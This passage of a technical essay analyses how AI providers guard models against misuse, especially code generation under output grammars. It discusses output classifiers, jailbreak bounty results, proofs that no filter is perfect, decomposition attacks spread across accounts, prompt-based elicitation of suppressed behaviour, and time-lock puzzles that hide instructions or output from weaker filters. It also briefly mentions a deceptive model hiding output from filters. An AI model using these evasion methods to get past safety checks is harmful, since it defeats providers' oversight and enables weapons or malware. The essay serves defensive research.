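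Against a user who controls the machine, training is the only one of these defences left, and the harmless answers have to lie inside the constraint. A developer could combine the two approaches by training one model to prefer a refusal signal to honeypot code, and honeypot code to harmful code. On a provider's servers, the signal would stay available, so honest customers would get a clear refusal and almost never an unrelated program. If a local user masked the signal, rescaling the remaining probabilities would preserve their ratios, so honeypot code would still be more likely than malware. The developer would have to test the model with and without the signal, because they couldn't learn how it behaves without the signal from tests where the signal was available.

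Such a model would still fail if someone running it locally retrained it or set a constraint that allows only harmful text. In those cases, the only protection is a model that lacks the knowledge to write the harmful program.

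## Checking finished outputs, and the limits of such checks

A provider can also check what the model writes with an output classifier, a separate model that reads a finished or partial answer and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the server withholds the answer or cuts it off. The check doesn't rely on the model to refuse, so it can catch harmful code even when a constraint has left the model no other way to answer.

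### When to stop an answer

A classifier has the most information when the answer is finished, but waiting until then delays the response to the user. Chat services usually send text as the model writes it, so their classifiers have to assess unfinished answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built one by training a language model to give a score after every token, predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful.

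The server can't undo a decision to stop an answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the scores after each of the first four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. The server stops at the third token, even though the score would have fallen back below the threshold at the fourth. Training therefore shifts gradually from grading each score separately to grading the highest score so far, which teaches the classifier not to flag answers too early.

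A classifier can also flag harmful text too late. Anthropic's system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, but in 117 of those cases the user would already have received harmful text before the block. Constrained output makes this easier to avoid. A program that runs code or reads a JSON record usually needs the whole text anyway, so the provider can hold back the answer until the classifier has checked all of it.

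The threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If p is the probability that an answer is harmful, blocking it is the better choice when

$$
p > \frac{c_{\text{block}}}{c_{\text{block}} + c_{\text{miss}}}
$$

where c_block is the cost of blocking an honest answer and c_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. If a miss is 99 times as costly, the provider should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. For help with a nerve agent the ratio might be far higher, and the classifier would then block a lot of innocent chemistry.

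### Why a constraint doesn't disable the check

A grammar limits which tokens the model can produce, but it doesn't affect a classifier that checks the finished output. The classifier works on the text the model actually wrote, so it doesn't depend on predicting that text from the constraint, as schema inspection does.

Blocking also differs from masking in a way that favours the defender. Masking always leaves some answer to return, whereas nothing replaces an answer that a classifier blocks. If A is the set of outputs that the classifier accepts, the chance that one attempt delivers a harmful answer is

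$$
\frac{\pi(H \cap C \cap A)}{\pi(C)}
$$

This can be small even if C lies wholly inside H, where no amount of training on harmless answers would help.

Suppose a code grammar makes 90% of answers harmful and the classifier misses one harmful answer in twenty. Each attempt then has a 4.5% chance of success. An attacker needs about 22 attempts on average, and the provider blocks about 19 of them, so it can notice the blocks and close the account. But the attacker can also look for a constraint whose harmful outputs the classifier mostly allows, tightening the constraint to get past the classifier instead of the model.

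None of this applies to someone who runs downloaded weights, because they can simply leave the classifier out.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Its "constitution" listed permitted and restricted subjects in ordinary language. Explaining school chemistry was permitted, for example, but purifying restricted chemicals was not. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers on both kinds of subject, and software then translated, reworded and disguised them to give the classifiers more varied examples.

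To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. Together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The most successful participant got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to six questions across all their attempts.

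However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%, but it did not go through the same thousands of hours of human testing as the prototype. Sharma and colleagues instead tested it on automated jailbreaks for chemical weapons questions, including kinds absent from its training. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone.

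One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a bug in the server software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

### Judging the request and the reply together

Attackers responded by getting the model to write answers the checker could not interpret. An answer in an agreed code can look harmless by itself, but the request usually has to explain the code to the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply alongside the request.

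Hiding an answer also makes it worse. On a set of hard science questions, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. Lower accuracy should matter for malware too, since a program with a few wrong characters may not run.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more than the two older classifiers. To save money, the team put a cheaper check in front of it. This check sends suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier instead of refusing them itself, so it can raise many false alarms without refusing anybody. In the final version, the check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's activations. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

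The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
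| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and none found a universal jailbreak. This version clearly needs less computation, but the gain in robustness is less certain because one vulnerability is little evidence. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the last one would occur about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but by their own measurements the older design's rate had already fallen to 0.073%.

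They mention in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort. Classifiers are also models that can be attacked, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken several that screen for prompt injection.

The probe is particularly relevant to output constraints because masking does not alter the internal signal that Howard and colleagues found. The provider can use a probe to act on that signal when the grammar has excluded every word the model could use to refuse.

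Nobody has published a test of these classifiers on malicious code or under a grammar. They may well refuse more harmless requests there, because many network administrators ask for port scanners, while few honest users ask how to purify a nerve agent. Sharma and colleagues saw the same problem on a smaller scale, when refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

### No program can judge every program

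Better classifiers make fewer mistakes, but there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any could be perfect. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from Rice's theorem (1953). According to the theorem, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No algorithm can perfectly detect harmful programs. For any program X, one can write a new program that runs X and then, if X finishes, deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful exactly when X finishes, so a perfect detector could tell whether any program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

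Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the argument assumes programs with unlimited time and memory, which real computers lack. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) examine how far the argument depends on this assumption. If the model can produce every finite text, a perfect check exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden. If no algorithm can, a check that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

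But if answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many, and a list of them with a verdict on each would be a perfect check. The list would be too long to use in practice, since there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that a model connected to external memory and tools is again capable of any computation, so the case with no length limit describes agents better than single answers.

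Amer and colleagues also show that their theorem sets no lower limit on the average error. For any pattern of ordinary use, there is a check that lets nothing forbidden through and blocks permitted answers as rarely as one likes, though they give no general way to build it. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that undecidability does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. A provider could release only programs that come with such a proof, but this would mean withholding many harmless ones.

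An ordinary Python grammar doesn't help the checker, because it doesn't limit what the programs can compute. The toy SQL grammar from vLLM is small enough to help, since it allows only sixteen queries and a person could quickly check them all.

Another option is to check actions instead of text. Software that observes everything a program does, and can stop it before each step, can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions. This works for an agent on the provider's own servers but not for malware, which runs on somebody else's computer.

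### When the meaning depends on the reader

Glukhov and colleagues also proved a result that holds for answers of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as encryption, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden after the transformation if the user can reverse it. For any innocent-looking answer, some transformation would turn a forbidden text into exactly that answer. Because the checker has no information about which transformations the user can reverse, it has to block every answer to be safe.

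This is compatible with the perfect list because Amer and colleagues treat the forbidden texts as a fixed set, while here the set depends on what the reader knows.

The proof depends on treating a possible hidden meaning as a real one. A cake recipe could in principle encode a weapon design, but almost none do. The proof also allows the transformation to be chosen after the answer is known, while a real user has to choose one in advance and explain it to the model. An exchange classifier can check that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof does not cover checks of this kind, though it would still be hard to predict what a complicated set of instructions will do.

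### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

A user can also split a harmful task into harmless requests and combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. No single answer is harmful, so even a perfect classifier of single answers would pass them all.

In the extreme case, the provider permits only two answers, "yes" and "no". If the model will answer any question about a forbidden text, the user can still extract it one bit at a time. Extracting a program of 10,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 80,000 correct answers. This attack is not very practical, but it shows that limiting the form of answers can't stop a leak completely.

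Realistic versions use larger parts, and the user has to know how they fit together. An attacker needs the same knowledge to write a detailed constraint, and another model may be able to supply it. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) describes an automated attack in which one model breaks up a forbidden question, sends the pieces to a better-guarded model, and extracts the needed information from the replies.

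A provider could respond by judging all of a user's requests together, but this works only if it can tell which requests come from the same person. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues studied attackers who spread their requests over accounts that the provider can't connect. The researchers built 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly, and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of functionality.

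They tested ten methods of deciding which requests to block, allowing each to refuse at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Each method either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these refusal limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

Sun and colleagues also proved that the result depends on how honest users behave. If honest users mostly keep long-standing accounts, requests from new accounts stand out and a defence can work against a single attempt. With enough retries, however, an attacker is almost certain to succeed for any fixed low rate of false refusals. Measures outside the requests would help, such as verifying identities or charging for new accounts.

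An attacker who works this way does not need a grammar. The model has no reason to refuse the individual requests, so honeypot code and refusal channels would never be used.

### Bringing back a suppressed behaviour

The last two results concern the model and the amount of computing a check can afford. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

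$$
P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+
$$

Safety training makes α small. A prompt can make it large again, because the model continues text in the manner of what came before. If each sentence in the style of P₋ is, on average, at least e^β times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, then n such sentences multiply the odds of bad behaviour by roughly e^(βn). Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt of

$$
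\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)
$$

sentences brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad part's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log(1/α) is 18, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, slightly more than four sentences are enough. Making α a hundred times smaller adds less than one sentence. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the conversation increases the required length in proportion to the instruction's own length.

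They tried this on Llama 2 13B chat by training a copy to show the unwanted side of agreeableness and having that copy write the prompts. The chat model's behaviour changed after about three sentences. *Mission Impossible* (2024) starts from different assumptions and reaches a similar conclusion, that an attacker with limited influence over the output can probably still find a jailbreak unless the model's answers are concentrated on extremely safe ones.

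The theorem assumes that α is above zero, that the two parts clearly differ, and that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt. Real models may not divide so neatly. The experiment also changed the tone of a model's answers, which is very different from getting it to write working malware, and no prompt can do that if the bad part can't program.

The theorem doesn't cover output classifiers, because they aren't part of the mixture. Wolf and colleagues consider a related defence, in which a perfect scorer picks the best of n answers. This lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only log(n)/β, or about 1.4 sentences for a thousand answers when β is 5. Unlike that scorer, which must always pick an answer, a classifier can reject them all.

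A prompt conditions the model's output on text that is already there, while a hard constraint conditions it on a property of text still to come. A prompt can shift the odds between harmful and harmless code and can make a refusal very unlikely, but it never brings the probability of a refusal to exactly zero. A constraint can remove refusals in one step, but it doesn't change the relative odds of the remaining answers, apart from the distortions caused by masking.

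Together they can do much more than either can alone. The hypothetical model trained with honeypot code refuses with probability 0.97, writes harmless code with probability 0.0297, and harmful code with probability 0.0003. Suppose a prompt makes harmful code 100 times as likely relative to everything else.

| Request | Harm in free text | Harm under a code grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.03% | 1% |
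| With the prompt | 2.9% | 50% |

A prompt can therefore undo the preference for harmless code that honeypot training creates.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter normally takes less compute to run than the model it protects. Anthropic, for example, protected Claude Opus 4 with a classifier built from the much smaller Claude Haiku 3.5. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that this difference in compute can make the filter fail.

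Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. The standard puzzle is to start with a number r and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. With r = 2, n = 33 and t = 10, the sequence runs 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, so the solution is 16. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can use a shortcut and just compute 2⁴. Cryptographers believe that when the primes and t are large, everyone else has to do all the squarings in order, and that extra computers don't help.

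Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to lock a harmful instruction, and hide the result in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model built for the purpose recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

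They proved a similar result for output filters, even ones that use more computing than the model. In this result, a specially built model hides harmful content in its answers behind a puzzle that would take any efficient filter too long to solve. They measure harm with an "oracle" that can solve the puzzle, and interpret this oracle as the real world reacting to the text.

This seems unlikely with a Python grammar. CodeSpear works on ordinary commercial models with the malicious request stated openly, and the attacker wants a program that runs. If nobody can find the harm in the answer without solving an impossibly long puzzle, the attacker can't use the answer either. Ball and colleagues also prove results about prompts in which the user and the model share a secret, but these require a model that cooperates. They are more relevant to a provider that suspects its model has been tampered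 with or is itself deceptive.

Ball and colleagues concede that their models behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses often become real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts, which exploited a flaw that people had considered only theoretical.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. Their proof doesn't directly cover Anthropic's probe, which is not entirely outside the model because it reads the model's activations. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, are more optimistic about building systems from separate parts. They split helpfulness and harmlessness into separate modules and proved that this construction is sound. Their proof still requires a harmlessness module that works, and Ball and colleagues give reasons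 to doubt that one always exists.

### Making attacks rare and costly

These theorems rule out a check that never fails, but a provider may be content with one that rarely fails. Sharma and colleagues give a simple model of how much such a check could help. An attacker must complete a series of steps and needs the language model's help with each. With an unguarded model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the classifiers, the attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and otherwise a half-detailed one that works half the time. The average chance of success per step is then 77%.

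Over 50 steps, the attacker's average chance of success falls from about 8% to about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues say this is only an illustration, and that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking again.

That caveat matters more for malware than for chemical weapons. A failed chemical synthesis can waste weeks and scarce materials, and the chemist may never learn what went wrong. A programmer can run the code, read the error message and ask for a correction within a minute. Programs may also need fewer steps. With the same figures, the chance of success over five steps falls only from 77% to 27%, and that is before the attacker corrects any mistakes.
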